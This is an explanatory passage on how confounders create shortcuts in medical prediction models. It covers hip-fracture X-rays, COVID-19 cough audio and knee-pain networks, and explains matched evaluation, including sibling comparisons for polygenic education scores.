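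Erasure is a useful test for shortcuts but an unreliable way to remove them, because it removes only the information that a linear classifier can detect. After erasure, linear classifiers could no longer recognise age or sex, but a small neural network still could. On ODIR-5K, it identified people aged 60 or over from RETFound's features with an AUC of 0.715 after erasure, compared with 0.722 before. A developer who erased the age direction and then trained a more flexible disease model on the remaining features could therefore bring the shortcut back.

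The test has not settled the dispute about race, because Sharma examined only age and sex, and neither retinal dataset includes ethnicity. An obvious next step would be to apply it to the Boston or Stanford X-rays, which have race labels. The matching also left out the hospital and the device that took each image, either of which can be a shortcut. The hip-fracture study in the next section matched patients on hospital variables like these.

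## Hip fractures in X-rays and COVID-19 in coughs

A New York model for detecting hip fractures in X-rays did no better than chance once researchers matched patients on hospital variables as well as personal ones. Similarly, a British model that detected COVID-19 from voice recordings lost most of its accuracy after researchers matched participants on symptoms, demographics and recruitment channel.

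### A fracture model that recognised the scanner

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients of the Mount Sinai hospitals for *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019). About 3% showed a fracture, according to software that read the radiologists' notes. A network pretrained on everyday photographs turned each X-ray into 2,048 features. The researchers condensed these into ten components and fitted a logistic regression to predict fracture from them.

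They also had five patient variables (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 hospital variables, including the scanner, the department, the order's priority and the wait for the X-ray. Models built on the image could predict all of them, with an AUC of 1.00 for the scanner and 0.79 for priority orders, compared with 0.78 for fracture. The hospital variables alone predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve this. The scanner can predict fracture because hospitals send different patients to different machines. Someone who has just fallen probably goes to the emergency department, while someone with long-standing hip pain may have an outpatient appointment.

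The test data contained 207 X-rays with fractures. The researchers paired these with a similar number of X-rays without fractures, which they chose first at random and then to match the fracture X-rays on more and more variables.

| X-rays without fractures | AUC | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.77 | |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| Also similar body mass, pain and recent falls | 0.67 | 0.09 |
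| Also similar hospital variables | 0.52 | 0.15 |

Hospital variables account for 60% of the total fall of 0.25, symptoms and body mass for 36%, and age and sex for only 4%, so the shortcut was barely demographic. These shares depend on the order of matching. The hospital's share may be too low, because matching on symptoms also happened to equalise the odds of fracture on the two most-used scanners. Part of the 0.09 fall attributed to symptoms and body mass is therefore probably due to the scanner. However, the patient variables did not include race, income or insurance, and a department could be a proxy for any of these.

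The 95% confidence interval for the last AUC runs from 0.46 to 0.58, so the model may have detected fractures slightly better than chance. The model was also weak. It learned from only 572 X-rays with fractures, all shrunk to 299 × 299 pixels, and the scanner was the best predictor of eight of its ten components. A thin fracture line was unlikely to survive that compression.

Badgeley and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a stronger hip-fracture detector, which Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide. It first located the hip joint, then analyzed it at much higher resolution. Its AUC was 0.99 on a random sample and remained 0.99 after matching, although there were fewer variables to match on.

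Even if a model is usually right, how it reaches its answer matters when a doctor combines its score with what she already knows. If the score is high partly because the patient is old and has fallen, and the doctor then raises her estimate for the same reasons, she counts that evidence twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient variables as if they were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together.

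### How recruitment tied infection to symptoms

Early in the pandemic, many researchers reported that software could detect COVID-19 from the sound of a cough. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, reviewed 93 such papers, 44 of which reported scores above 0.90. They then tested the idea on recordings the UK government had collected of 67,842 people coughing, breathing out sharply and reading a sentence aloud. Each person also had a result from a PCR test, the standard laboratory test for the virus.

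On the spoken sentence, the best type of model reached an AUC of 0.846 for randomly held-out people and 0.619 for a matched test set. On a single cough, it fell from 0.790 to 0.561. The drop from 0.846 slightly exaggerates the effect of matching, because the model that scored 0.846 was trained on a larger, random sample. The model that scored 0.619 on matched people scored 0.800 on unmatched ones.

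Participants came through two channels. Test and Trace, the health service's testing programme, mainly tested people who had symptoms or had been near an infected person, and at first the study contacted its users only after a positive result. REACT-1 was a survey that tested random members of the public. Pigoli, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Design and Analysis for Robust Machine Learning*, give the counts for the first nine months:

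| Recruitment channel | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Test and Trace | 13,035 | 962 |
| REACT-1 | 164 | 22,857 |

*Correspondence Is Not Transfer* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that recruitment channel alone predicted infection in the main training data with an AUC of 0.997. The channel was audible only indirectly, through differences between the participants. Pigoli and colleagues counted symptoms in 97% of infected participants, compared with 23% of the others. The median age of the infected participants was also 12 years lower.

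COVID-19 causes symptoms, but recruitment made the link between symptoms and infection stronger in the study than it is in the general population. People who entered the study after feeling ill tended to be infected, while those picked by a random survey tended to be uninfected. Coppock and colleagues calculated that a yes-or-no question about symptoms would predict infection with an AUC of about 0.73 in the general population. Among their participants, it reached 0.85, matching the best audio model.

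### Why a symptom checklist was the right baseline

Symptoms are not purely a confounder here. The virus causes a cough and the cough changes the recording, so symptoms are also a mediator, and matching on them removes part of the real effect of COVID-19 on the voice. Coppock and colleagues accepted this because people already know whether they have a cough. A phone app that detects one adds nothing to a questionnaire, so audio is useful only if it picks up something that people cannot report themselves. (They note exceptions, such as passive monitoring, or people with a reason to lie.)

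To compare the two fairly, the researchers drew a test sample with symptom rates similar to those in the general population, 65% among infected people and 20% among uninfected people. A model that used only symptoms and demographics had an AUC of 0.757, and the audio model had 0.733. Combining them gave 0.787.

The gain of 0.03 is statistically clear, so the audio contained some information that the questionnaire lacked, though it may not have been information about COVID-19. The researchers balanced age and sex in this sample and set the share of people with symptoms, but these constraints did not cover recruitment channel, which could still have affected the recordings. The gain also did not reliably make screening more useful. When the researchers weighed infections prevented against needless isolation, the combined model was better than the questionnaire in some conditions and worse in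 others.

### How to run a matched evaluation

The two studies followed much the same procedure, which works for any model whose test data include the suspected confounders.

1. **Choose the variables.** List everything on record that is associated with the target and could leave a trace in the input, and do so before seeing any results. Coppock and colleagues chose recruitment channel, age in ten-year bands, gender, asthma, four specific symptoms and whether the person had any symptom at all.
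2. **Pair cases with controls.** With a few categories, sort people into cells that share every value and keep equal numbers of cases and controls from each, discarding the surplus at random. With many variables, exact matches run out. Badgeley and colleagues instead calculated an overall dissimilarity between patients and took the closest unused control for each case. Comparing siblings, as in "Polygenic scores for education", is another way of matching.
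3. **Check the balance.** Try to predict the target from the matching variables alone in the matched sample. The AUC should be close to 0.50. Then check variables that were not part of the matching.
4. **Retest the model with intervals.** Run the unchanged model on the matched sample and on a random sample of the same size, so that the smaller sample is not mistaken for the effect of matching. Calculate the confidence interval by resampling people, not recordings or images, because several X-rays of one patient are not independent evidence. If the pairing involves chance, repeat it.

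Researchers cannot take the third step for granted. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (Kafentzis and Arvaniti, 2026) examined a Swedish set of voice recordings from 68 people, some with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease that becomes more common with age. Eight of the 37 controls analysed had no patient within five years of their age, although the original publication described patients and controls as matched to within five years. Because some people had contributed more recordings than others, averaging over recordings instead of people reversed the apparent direction of the age difference. Kafentzis and Arvaniti drew new matched samples and confirmed that age (AUC 0.510) and gender (0.479) no longer predicted the disease.

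Matching can also create an imbalance. *Comparator Loss* (2025), a study of speech in people at risk of losing their voice, needed extra recordings of healthy volunteers to balance age and sex. As a result, the healthy group had more recordings made under controlled conditions, a difference that a model could use as a shortcut.

Matching balanced the COVID-19 study well but not completely. After matching, recruitment channel predicted infection with an AUC of 0.50. But when Pigoli and colleagues predicted infection from participants' recorded characteristics, without any audio, they still reached 0.59 on the matched test set, and their audio model reached only 0.60. The characteristics probably still predicted infection because the matching covered only some symptoms and left out others, such as fever, fatigue and loss of taste. The audio model's remaining accuracy might also come from symptoms.

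Coppock and colleagues also tested for leftover confounding by replacing the sound features of each infected person with those of the most similar uninfected person. None of the features then came from anyone with COVID-19, so a model that detected only the disease should have fallen to 0.50. Their simplest model fell from 0.60 to 0.55. They suspect that unrecorded differences, such as background noise, explain some of the remaining signal, but call the evidence inconclusive.

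### Matching the training data as well

Matching only the test set shows how much a finished model depends on the confounder, but not how good a model could be without it. During training, a strong shortcut can keep a model from learning a weaker real signal, and that model will then fail on matched people even though the signal exists. Training on matched people, as Sharma did with glaucoma, removes the shortcut.

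Coppock and colleagues did both. The table gives the AUCs of their best type of model on the spoken sentence.

| Training data | Unmatched test set | Matched test set | Matched test set, later participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched (25,897 people) | 0.800 | 0.619 | 0.621 |
| Matched (5,198 people) | 0.760 | 0.635 | 0.604 |

Matched training raised the AUC slightly on one matched test set and lowered it slightly on the other, so there is no sign that the first model missed a strong signal. But the matched training set was only a fifth of the size, so the loss of data could have hidden a modest gain. Training on 5,198 unmatched people would have separated the effect of matching from the effect of having less data.

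The second model also did surprisingly well on the unmatched test set, scoring 0.760. To keep more people in the training data, the researchers had not matched it on recruitment channel, so the model may have picked up some signal of how people were recruited.

The COPD study offers some evidence that a shortcut can keep a model from learning a real signal. On age-matched people, models trained on voice features without age reached AUCs of 0.665 to 0.717, while models that also received age during training reached 0.531 to 0.679. Kafentzis and Arvaniti conclude that the second group had relied on age and learned less from the voice. The estimates are very uncertain because there were only about two dozen matched pairs, and the interval around 0.717 runs from 0.552 to 0.859.

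Matched training removes useful predictive information when the link between confounder and disease is real. Older people have more hip fractures, but a model trained on age-matched patients cannot learn that pattern. Half the patients in its training sample are also ill, so developers have to recalibrate its risk estimates before a clinic can use them.

### Are matched patients simply harder cases?

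One objection to matched evaluation is that it sets an unrealistic task. In the matched COVID-19 test set, 93% of participants had symptoms, whether or not they were infected. The model therefore had to tell COVID-19 from other illnesses, whereas most uninfected people in the general population feel well. Matching also discarded 84% of the original test set, often easy cases such as infected people with a cough and healthy people without one.

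The objection is correct that an AUC of 0.619 does not predict how the model would perform in public screening, and the 0.733 from the simulated population is a better guide. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) raises the same concern about cough studies that select cases and controls separately, since neither group may resemble the people who come for screening. But the matched result shows whether the recording reveals anything beyond the matched variables. A model that fails this test can still be useful in a clinic, as long as nobody buys it believing that it detects the virus from the sound of a cough.

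Harder cases probably don't explain the fracture model's drop in performance. Matching on age and sex raised the average age of the test patients from 67 to 75, and older hips are probably harder to read, yet the AUC fell by only 0.01. The Adelaide model's performance did not fall. Whether a fracture is visible doesn't depend on which scanner took the picture, so a model that detects fractures should still perform well after matching on the scanner.

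Measures other than the AUC need care, because some depend on how common fractures are. Suppose a model detects 80% of fractures and correctly clears 80% of healthy hips. In a matched sample, where half the patients have a fracture, 80% of the patients it flags have one, but at Mount Sinai's fracture rate of 3%, only 11% of them would.

### Validation in 2025 and 2026

Hospitals already use commercial fracture software, and researchers have begun to test its effect on patients. *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* (Novak, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in emergency departments and minor injury units at four English NHS trusts. The trial began recruiting in January 2026. Each site switches the software on and off in alternate months for six months, and the researchers then compare how many patients had unnecessary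 appointments or had to return because of a wrong diagnosis. They expect it to be the first randomised trial of the clinical and economic effects of fracture software in emergency care.

The trial compares each hospital with itself, so differences in scanners and patients between hospitals cannot distort the result. It can therefore show whether the software helps, even if the software uses shortcuts. Its estimate of the software's accuracy will be less reliable, because the specialists whose reports count as the correct answer can see the software's output. In *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection*, Deffaa, Pape and colleagues (2026) in Leipzig studied whether such software changes how often a hospital has to call children back. They write that evidence of clinical benefit is still lacking.

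Researchers have mostly tested audio models on other datasets, with poor results. In *Why ML-based cough models do not generalize*, Zhang, Teijeiro and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect tuberculosis from coughs. The best one had an AUC of 0.76 in Zambia, where it was trained, but 0.58 on CODA, a collection from seven countries in Asia and Africa. The AUC of a simple model that used age, sex, symptoms and medical history fell less, from 0.75 to 0.66. Zhang and colleagues also cite a test in Peru of models from a CODA competition. Those models had scored 0.689 to 0.743 on the original data but scored 0.480 to 0.615 in Peru.

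A test in another country changes the patients, the phones and the procedure at once, so it can show that a model fails without showing why. Zhang and colleagues found two causes. When they closely replicated the winning competition model, the replica's average predicted risk rose with the tuberculosis rate of the person's country, even among people without the disease. The model was apparently recognising countries, perhaps from the phones used there. In Zambia, several devices had recorded the same people simultaneously, so the recordings were very closely matched. Models trained on one device still generally did worse on another, and training on several devices helped.

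Newer audio models have not improved COVID-19 detection on matched data. He and colleagues applied three pretrained models to the matched British test set and obtained AUCs of 0.54 to 0.58, about the same as Coppock and colleagues had with coughs. They also trained the models to link each recording to its speaker's age, sex and symptoms. Compared with training on shuffled profiles, this made the speaker's sex easier to recognise, but it did not consistently improve disease prediction in any of four datasets.

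Recording conditions are harder to match on because few studies document them. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) proposes running the classifier on the parts of a recording that contain no speech, a check that doesn't require this documentation. In several widely used clinical speech datasets, classifiers could often separate patients from controls using these parts alone. Kafentzis and Arvaniti had access only to calculated voice features, and they could not rule out that differences in recording conditions produced their COPD result.

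## Knee pain predicted from X-rays

Two research teams trained the same type of neural network on knee X-rays from the same patients and drew almost opposite lessons. The first team's network predicted how much pain patients reported, and the team concluded that it had found physical causes of pain that radiologists overlook, especially in Black patients. The second team's networks predicted whether people avoid refried beans or beer, which a knee X-ray cannot show. If a network can predict someone's diet by recognising their demographic group, it might predict pain the same way.

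Both teams used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study at five US sites that followed people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it.

### Measuring how much of the gap severity explains

Radiologists usually rate knee osteoarthritis with the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which runs from 0 to 4. Grote and Keeling (2022) point out in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* that the grade's developers worked with a White British population decades ago, so it may miss some causes of pain in other groups.

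Patients in the study also rated the pain in each knee from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. Black patients scored an average of 10.6 points lower than the others, 97% of whom were White. Either Black patients' knees had damage that the grade doesn't measure, or something outside the knee, such as stress, made their pain worse.

To find out, researchers from Stanford, Harvard, the University of Chicago and Berkeley, who published their study in 2021, trained a network to predict the pain score from the X-ray. It also had to predict the radiologists' grade and 18 other signs of disease, which was meant to steer it towards medically relevant features. They trained it on 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 others. They then fitted a regression to the test patients:

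pain = a + b × race + c × severity

Here b is the gap in pain between Black and other patients with the same severity score, so severity accounts for a share 1 − b / 10.6 of the overall gap. The value of b was 9.7 using the radiologists' grade as the measure of severity and 6.1 using the network's score. The researchers repeated the calculation for the gaps in pain by income and education.

| Groups compared | Gap, no control | Gap, same grade | Gap, same network score | Share explained by grade | Share explained by network |
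|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

The 95% confidence interval for the 43% runs from 33% to 56%.

### How recognising race could inflate the share

A score that encoded race and nothing else would seem to close the gap too. It would if the researchers had subtracted the predictions from the reported pain and compared what remained. In this regression it would not, because race is already in the equation. Among patients of the same race, such a score would be unrelated to pain, so c would be zero and the gap would stay at 10.6. (If the score identified race perfectly, the regression could not separate the two and would have no unique answer.)

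The danger is a score that mixes race with a real signal. The regression leaves a gap of

b = 10.6 − c × d

where d is the difference between the groups' average severity scores. The value of c comes from comparing patients of the same race, but d comes from comparing the races.

Suppose a network only reproduces the radiologists' grade, converted to points of pain so that c is 1. Black patients score 0.9 points worse on it, which leaves a gap of 9.7. Suppose the network also detects race and adds 3.6 points of severity for every Black patient. The order of patients within each race is unchanged and c is still 1, but d rises to 4.5. The remaining gap is 6.1 and the share is 43%, as published, although the network detects no additional damage. An addition like this reduces the prediction error, so training would push the network towards it.

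The network's overall accuracy doesn't rule out a shortcut through race. The network explained 16% of the variance in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. Race alone would explain about 6%, judging by the size of the racial gap in pain and the spread of the scores, so the network can't have relied only on race. But by the same rough calculation, the grade and race together would explain about 15%.

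### Checks within groups and across sites

The most informative check compared patients within the same group. The network predicted pain better than the grade did among Black patients, among other patients, and within both income groups and both education groups. Adding the same constant to every prediction in a group cannot improve the correlation within that group, so the network must detect something related to pain that the grade misses and that varies among people of the same race.

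Controlling for race, income and education only lowered the slope between the network's score and pain from 0.94 to 0.83. A longer list of controls, including the recruitment site, age, sex, body mass index, past knee injuries, smoking and drinking, lowered it to 0.77. Because body weight affects both knee pain and the X-ray, the researchers also tested the network within four bands of body mass index, and in each band it predicted pain better than the grade did.

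To check for a site shortcut, the researchers trained networks on four sites and tested them on the fifth. Averaged over the five held-out sites, the score accounted for 31% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 7% for the grade. Recognising sites cannot help a network much at a site it has never seen, so most of the result does not depend on a site shortcut. A race shortcut, however, would still work at any new site where race and pain are linked in the same way.

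The researchers also checked whether the network had only refined what radiologists already record. Cutting its score into five levels, like the grade, barely reduced its accuracy. The grade and the 18 other signs together explained 73% of the variance in the score, but controlling for them did not weaken the score's link with pain. When the researchers masked small areas of the image, the area around the joint influenced the prediction most. This is weak evidence against a shortcut, because the chest studies found that traces of race can be spread across a whole X-ray.

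These checks make it unlikely that the network only recognises groups. They do not show that the full 43% comes from damage, because adding a constant to every prediction for one race would not change any comparison within that race.

### Training without Black patients

An experiment on the training data comes closer to testing for such a constant. The researchers removed all Black patients from the training set and compared the resulting network with five others trained on equally large but diverse samples. The diverse networks reduced the racial gap by an average of 4.9 times as much as the grade did, and the network trained without Black patients reduced it by 2.3 times as much.

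The researchers took this as evidence that diverse training data help a network find causes of pain in underserved patients. That is plausible, because some kinds of damage may be rare among White patients. But a race shortcut would produce the same result, because a network trained without any Black patients has almost no chance to learn that Black patients report more pain.

The weaker network may provide the more convincing evidence. It narrowed the gap by about a fifth, 2.3 times the grade's 9%, and a learned link between race and pain can hardly explain that reduction. Some of it could still reflect weight or poverty, if the network learned among White patients that these go with pain. The rest of the 43% could come from damage, race or both. Reporting how well each network ranked Black patients by pain would help distinguish these explanations, since recognising their race would not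 improve that ranking.

### Refried beans and beer

Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health published the second study in 2024. According to *Beer, beans, and medicine* (Witherspoon, 2025), they used more than 25,000 X-rays from 4,789 patients, who had reported their diet when they enrolled. The networks reached an AUC of 0.63 for predicting which patients avoided refried beans and 0.73 for predicting which avoided beer.

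The pain network's predictions correlated with reported pain at 0.40. If pain scores followed a bell curve, that would correspond to an AUC of about 0.68 for distinguishing the half of patients in more pain from the half in less. So the pain network was roughly as accurate as the networks that predicted diet.

A model can predict diet from an X-ray by using anything that affects both the image and what people eat and drink. Men's and women's knees differ in size and shape, and men drink more beer. Refried beans are more familiar in some ethnic groups and parts of the country than in others. The clinical centre is an especially easy cue to detect. In a separate paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained a network that identified the centre with over 95% accuracy, and found that patients' demographics and outcomes differed considerably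 between centres.

Sex alone probably does not explain the beer result. A network that used only sex, and recognised it perfectly, would reach an AUC of 0.73 only if the share of women were 46 percentage points higher among people who avoid beer than among those who drink it (0.5 + 0.46 / 2 = 0.73). Several weaker cues could add up to the same AUC. Hill said in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* that the problem "goes beyond bias from clues of race or gender", since a network could even learn to predict the year of the X-ray. When the researchers tried to remove one cue, the networks relied on others, and the corrections had little effect.

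Hill and colleagues concluded that a claim to have discovered a new medical pattern needs much stronger evidence than an accurate prediction. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports that they also acknowledged a limit of their own tests, which showed that a network can learn a cue but not that it uses the cue when trained for another task.

### Predicting an implausible target as a warning test

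Other researchers can use the same method by keeping the images and the network but replacing the target with something the images could not plausibly show. If the network still predicts it, accuracy on the real target is not enough to show that the network detects the intended signal.

The test works best when the implausible target is linked to the suspected confounders about as strongly as the real one is. A network might fail to predict people's favourite colour only because colour preferences hardly differ between groups or sites, and that failure would be little evidence about whether a pain model uses shortcuts. Even when the network succeeds, as it did for beer avoidance with an AUC of 0.73, the result does not measure how much of the pain prediction is a shortcut, because beer avoidance may depend mostly on sex and site while a pain model might depend on race or weight.

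The diet result refutes a simple argument for the pain model. That argument, which appears in slides about the pain study on the National Academies website, is that if pain can be predicted from an image of the knee, the pain is in the knee. The same reasoning would wrongly place a dislike of beer in the knee. Grote and Keeling make the related criticism that the pain researchers assumed causes inside the knee without giving a causal explanation. The within-group checks are better evidence than the argument in the slides, and Hill and colleagues' results do not directly undermine them.

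### Why adjusting for race could hide a real finding

Removing race from the network's features, as Orlichenko and colleagues did with brain scans, could in this case erase the discovery along with the shortcut.

If years of heavy work have damaged many Black patients' knees in a way the grade misses, removing whatever correlates with race would also remove some signs of that damage. Subtracting each group's average pain would be worse, because it would erase the pain gap between groups that the damage is claimed to explain.

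There is some reason to expect damage of this kind. In *Socioeconomic Status and the Experience of Pain*, Cutler, Meara and Stewart (2020) found that physically demanding jobs and obesity each explain about a third of the gap in knee pain between education levels, while psychological traits explain little. (David Cutler also worked on the pain model.) Heavy work and excess weight both strain the joint. But weight is also visible in the soft tissue around the knee, so a network could use it without detecting any damage.

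### Evidence that would separate damage from group recognition

The network's own score cannot settle the question, so answering it requires another measure of damage or a comparison that holds the group constant. One such comparison is between a patient's two knees, which share the patient's race, income, diet and stress, and usually appear on the same X-ray.

| Test | If the network detects overlooked damage | If it recognises groups |
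|---|---|---|
| Predict which of a patient's two knees hurts more | Beats the grade | No better than the grade |
| Add Black patients to the training data | Ranks Black patients by pain more accurately | Shifts their average score but not their ranking |
| Compare scores with MRI findings in patients of the same race and grade | Higher scores go with more damage | No link |
| Replace knees with a high score but a low grade | Pain falls as much as it does after other knee replacements | Less relief |

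Success in the first test would show that the network detects something in the knee, but not how much of the racial gap that feature explains. To find out, researchers need to measure damage independently in both groups.

The pain researchers had MRI scans for 22% of their observations. In these patients, controlling for the MRI findings reduced the racial gap in pain by only 2%, while controlling for the network's score reduced it by 52%. This fits poorly with their interpretation that overlooked damage causes half the gap, since MRI shows cartilage, the meniscus and bone marrow more directly than an X-ray does and might be expected to reveal more of that damage. The MRI findings may have accounted for so little of the gap because the researchers condensed them into ten yes-or-no variables, which could have discarded much of the relevant detail. The network also predicted pain better than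 these variables did, explaining 20% of the variance compared with 14%.

In a simulation, replacing the grade with the network's score raised the proportion of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for replacement surgery from 11% to 22%. The operation removes damaged tissue, so it may do little for a patient whose high score reflects race or poverty.

### Research from 2026

Newer work has confirmed the mismatch between pain and X-ray grade but not its cause. *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes* (Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh et al., 2026) sorted 20,030 patients at Emory into three clusters by age, X-ray grade, pain and other illnesses. One cluster had severe pain but only moderate grades. Black patients made up 54% of it, compared with 29% and 31% of the other two. Patients in this cluster were less likely to receive a knee replacement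 than those in the cluster with the highest grades, even after adjustment for pain, grade and race. The data did not include income, education or insurance, so they cannot show whether the extra pain came from the knee.

Emory's dataset is public and links X-rays to pain scores, so it is suitable for testing the pain network on new patients. Such tests are uncommon in this field. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression* (2026) reviewed 33 studies that predicted the disease's progression from medical images. It found that 97% trained their models on the Osteoarthritis Initiative and only 27% tested them on outside data. Models that predicted surgery had the highest median AUC, at 0.87, but the review warns that surgery also reflects access to care. A network could therefore predict surgery partly by identifying which patients can get an operation.

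## Polygenic scores for education

A polygenic score predicts a trait, such as how long someone will stay in education, by adding up the small associations of many DNA variants. One such score explained 18% of the variance in national exam results among British 16-year-olds, a larger share than brain scans explained of the variance in American children's IQ. But *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs* (Lin, Procopio and colleagues, 2025) found that the scores' associations with cognitive and educational traits were on average 57% as strong between twins as between unrelated people. Much of the scores' predictive power therefore comes from differences between families.

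### How researchers build a score

The weights come from a genome-wide association study (GWAS), which measures millions of variants in many people and estimates how strongly each one is associated with the trait. At each variant, a person carries zero, one or two copies of a particular version, called an allele. The score of person i is

S_i = w_1 x_i1 + w_2 x_i2 + … + w_J x_iJ

where x_ij is the number of copies at variant j and w_j is its weight. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so software adjusts the weights to avoid counting the same signal twice.

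Each variant predicts so little that studies need very large samples. According to *Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences*, the first large GWAS of education, in 2013, covered about 125,000 people and found three variants, which explained about 0.02% of the differences in schooling. The twin study used weights from a GWAS of 3 million people, which Okbay, Wu and colleagues (2022) published in *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families*.

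A variant has a direct genetic effect if inheriting it changes a person's own schooling. But a GWAS gives weight to any variant that is correlated with schooling, whatever the reason.

### Why a variant can predict schooling without affecting it

One reason is population stratification, in which ancestry is associated with both the frequency of a variant and the trait. If a region has poor schools, any variant more common there will predict shorter schooling, even if the variant has no effect. The DNA predictions in the Philadelphia cohort, which mixed two ancestry groups, were an extreme case.

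Geneticists usually restrict a GWAS to people of similar ancestry and then control for principal components, the main axes along which people's DNA varies. This form of confound regression removes broad ancestry differences but can miss finer regional ones. *Within-sibling attenuation of polygenic risk score accuracy* (2026) found that controlling for more components did not consistently reduce the loss of accuracy when scores from the UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million people, were tested on siblings.

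Parents' genes can also affect a child through the home. Kong, Thorleifsson and colleagues (2018), in *The nature of nurture*, called this genetic nurture. A parent has two copies of each stretch of DNA and passes on one. The other copy cannot act in the child's body, but it may have influenced the parent's education and therefore the home. In 21,637 Icelanders, a score built from the untransmitted alleles had an effect on schooling 29.9% as large as that of the score built from the transmitted alleles. An ordinary GWAS includes some of this effect in its estimates for the child's variants, because the child shares half of each parent's DNA.

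That 29.9% may overstate parents' influence. Untransmitted alleles can also predict schooling because of population stratification, or because they are correlated with other alleles that the child did inherit. *Interpreting population- and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding* describes this problem and cites research on parents' siblings suggesting that little of the estimated effect may come from the parents themselves.

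The third reason is assortative mating, the tendency of people to have children with partners like themselves. Lin and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.5 between spouses' education. A child who inherits one schooling variant from her mother therefore tends to inherit others from her father, and the GWAS credits the first variant with part of their effect. Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues (2025), in *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, give the formula for a population in which this pattern has become stable:

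β = δ / (1 − r)

Here δ is a variant's direct effect, β is the effect a GWAS would estimate, and r is the correlation between the parents' direct genetic components for the trait. If r were 0.2, every weight would be 25% too large. In this case, the extra prediction comes from genes elsewhere in the child's own genome.

### The height gradient that disappeared

Research on height shows how much slight stratification can distort polygenic scores. From 2012 onwards, several studies reported that average height scores rose from southern to northern Europe, and concluded that natural selection had favoured taller people in the north. Most took their weights from GIANT, a consortium that had pooled 79 studies of 253,288 people. Two teams then repeated the analysis with weights from the UK Biobank, whose participants have more uniform ancestry. *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height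 in UK Biobank* (Berg, Harpak and colleagues, 2019) found no north–south gradient. *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* (Sohail, Maier and colleagues, 2019) found that the differences between populations were much smaller.

The two height studies otherwise agreed closely, with a genetic correlation of 0.94. To see how they could still disagree about populations, consider the difference between two populations' average scores:

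D = 2 Σ w_j d_j

where d_j is the difference in the frequency of variant j. Without selection, variants that increase height should be about as likely to be more common in the south as in the north, so the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. Now suppose that northerners are taller partly because of their diet, and that the GWAS does not fully correct for this. Each weight then contains a small error, k × d_j, which adds 2k Σ d_j² to the difference. Squares are never negative, so these errors accumulate instead of cancelling. Sohail and colleagues found evidence of such errors in GIANT, where alleles more common in Britain than in Tuscany tended to appear to increase height. In the UK Biobank they did not.

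Before 2019, a dataset of about 17,500 sibling pairs seemed to confirm the gradient. Sibling comparisons should be immune to stratification, but Berg and colleagues and Sohail and colleagues both found that the published weights partly reflected ancestry. The researchers who had released the weights traced the problem to a computational bug, and the gradient was absent from the corrected version.

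Differences in average education scores between regions or ancestry groups deserve at least as much suspicion. Schooling depends heavily on local institutions, which creates more environmental differences that population stratification can make look genetic.

### Comparing brothers and sisters

Comparing siblings, as researchers did for brain size, is a strong form of matching. Ordinary matching balances only recorded variables, but comparing siblings also balances unrecorded factors they share, including their parents, ancestry and usually home. The method is more convincing for DNA than for brain size because each child inherits one of each parent's two alleles at random.

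For unrelated people, the regression of a trait Y on the score is

Y_i = a + β_P S_i + e_i

and for two siblings in the same family it is

Y_1 − Y_2 = β_W (S_1 − S_2) + e

The population coefficient, β_P, is the expected difference in the trait between two strangers whose scores differ by one unit. The within-family coefficient, β_W, is the expected difference between two siblings whose scores differ by the same amount. A regression on family averages gives a between-family coefficient, β_B:

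mean Y = a + β_B × (mean S) + e

If the score predicted the trait only through direct effects, all three coefficients would be equal. β_B includes direct effects and any other differences between families, so β_B − β_W measures the signal from stratification, parental effects and assortative mating. With random mating, a quarter of the variance in scores lies within sibling pairs and three quarters between them, so β_P = ¼β_W + ¾β_B. If β_W were 0.20 and β_B were 0.40, the coefficient among unrelated people, β_P, would be 0.35.

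### Twins in England and Wales

Lin and colleagues used the Twins Early Development Study, which follows twins born between 1994 and 1996. They estimated the population coefficients from 6,972 unrelated people and the within-family coefficients from 3,306 pairs of fraternal twins. Fraternal twins are genetically like ordinary siblings, with the advantage of being the same age. Not everyone took every test, so the cognitive results use about 2,200 unrelated people and 1,060 pairs at each age.

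A polygenic score for intelligence predicted performance on the cognitive tests, and the polygenic score for education predicted school results and attainment. The coefficients are standardised, so they are roughly equivalent to correlations.

| Trait | Unrelated people | Within twin pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability, childhood | 0.20 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Cognitive ability, adolescence | 0.25 | 0.13 | 52% |
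| Cognitive ability, age 25 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 51% |
| Primary school grades | 0.30 | 0.16 | 54% |
| National exams at 16 (GCSE) | 0.43 | 0.25 | 59% |
| Entering university | 0.32 | 0.11 | 36% |
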